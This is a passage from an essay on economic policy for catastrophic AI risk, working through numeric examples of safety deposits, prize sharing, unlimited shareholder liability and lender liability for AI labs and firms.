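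A government could instead require a lab to deposit money before releasing a model and return the deposit only if the release is safe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) proposes this for a race in which the winner takes everything and a catastrophe would hurt both competitors.

Suppose releasing a system costs a lab 9. There is a 90% chance that the system works and wins a prize, and a 10% chance that it causes a catastrophe costing each of two labs 90. The risk of catastrophe costs each lab 9 on average whichever lab releases the system, so it doesn't affect a lab's choice of whether to go first. A lab will therefore race for any prize above 10. Without a rival, it would wait until the prize reached 20, and someone who counted both labs' losses would wait until it reached 30. With a prize of 15, a lab that goes first expects to lose 4.5, but it goes ahead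 because it expects to lose 9 if its rival goes first.

Tan proposes that a lab hand capital to an independent custodian before releasing a system. The lab would lose the money if it released the system without independent safety certification, even if no harm occurred. Payment would therefore not depend on anyone being able to sue after a catastrophe.

Tan calculates that the deposit would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe to each lab, or 180 in this example, and concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin. But in the equation behind this result, a lab loses the deposit only if its system turns out to be unsafe, which happens 10% of the time here. In Tan's description, a lab loses the deposit whenever it releases without a certificate, and under that rule 18 would be enough. A smaller deposit of 9 would raise the threshold only from 10 to 20, so a lab racing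 for a prize of 25 would forfeit the deposit and release anyway.

Tan would therefore also share the prize. Guaranteeing the loser a third of it would raise the threshold to 30 without any deposit, because losing the race would be less bad.

Posted capital could also work for the firm worth 80. Suppose the firm lost its deposit whenever an inspector refused a certificate, and the inspector caught skipped work half the time. A deposit of about 14 would be enough to get the work done, even though the firm couldn't pay for a disaster that does 500 of harm. The firm can afford the deposit because the penalty is tied to failed inspections, which are common among careless firms, rather than to disasters, which are rare. But the deposit becomes less useful as the certificate becomes less reliable, and it would be worthless if the inspector went easy on the firm.

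### Making shareholders pay

Hansmann and Kraakman's *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991) proposed removing shareholders' limited liability when a company harms outsiders. Each shareholder would owe unpaid damages in proportion to her holding.

If the firm worth 80 did 500 of harm, an investor with 5% would lose shares worth 4 and owe another 21. Shareholders together would bear the whole 500, so they would want the safety work, and the shareholders of the small lab in the earlier example would choose its cautious plan over its fast one. Because each investor owes only her own portion, she does not have to worry about whether the others can pay.

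Collecting the money would be hard. Shareholders could sell to people with few assets, or to funds in countries that would not enforce the judgment. Many of the remaining shareholders would be savers who had never chosen the company. If Anthropic did $16 trillion of harm, somebody who owned $1,000 of its stock at the offering price would owe nearly another $10,000. An index fund that faced such a bill might sell its shares instead of trying to make the lab safer.

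The rule makes more sense for large shareholders who can influence a lab. Google, for example, could make safety audits a condition of supplying computing power. A law limited to such investors would apply to those with money and some means of monitoring, though they might respond by reducing their stakes.

### When making lenders pay causes more accidents

*How Liable Should a Lender Be?* (Pitchford 1995) shows that making lenders pay for a borrower's accidents can make accidents more likely, even though lenders usually have more money than a small borrower and can set conditions on the loan.

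Suppose an owner with no money borrows 20 to start a firm. The firm earns 100 in a year without a disaster and nothing in a year with one. A disaster does 500 of harm. The chance of a disaster is 10%, or 5% if the owner takes care. Taking care requires effort that is as bad for him as losing 3. The lender cannot see whether he takes care.

If the lender isn't liable, competition from other lenders leads her to ask for about 21 at the end of a harm-free year. The owner then has 79 to lose. Taking care saves him 5% of that, or nearly 4, so he does.

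If the lender has to pay for the harm, she must recover another 25 on average. The owner has nothing after a disaster, so she can recover it only in harm-free years and would have to ask for about 47. That leaves the owner with only 53 to lose. Taking care then saves him about 2.6, which is too little to make it worthwhile, so he stops. The lender expects this and asks for about 78. Victims now get paid, but the chance of a disaster has doubled to 10%.

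Limiting the lender's liability can avoid this. In the example, the owner still takes care if the lender owes no more than 360, so partial liability compensates victims for most of their losses without causing more accidents.

The result also depends on lenders competing. Suppose there is only one lender, and care costs the owner 1 instead of 3. Without liability, the lender does best to demand the whole 100, so the owner has nothing to lose and takes no care. If she is liable for the full 500, she does better to demand 80, which leaves the owner with 20 to lose, just enough to make him careful.

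Liability also works better if the lender can see what the owner does. In the first example, care costs 3 and saves a fully liable lender 25 on average, so she would insist on it. But the law can discourage her from monitoring the owner. Since 1996, US law on polluted land has generally protected lenders who hold a site as security and take no part in managing it, which gives them a reason to stay out of the owner's decisions.

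The danger Pitchford describes is greatest for small firms whose owners have little left after paying their lenders. Anthropic's shareholders had about $1.5 trillion to lose at the offering price, so somewhat more expensive loans or computing power would hardly weaken their interest in avoiding a disaster. But the same rule could make the owner less careful at a startup that runs mainly on borrowed money.
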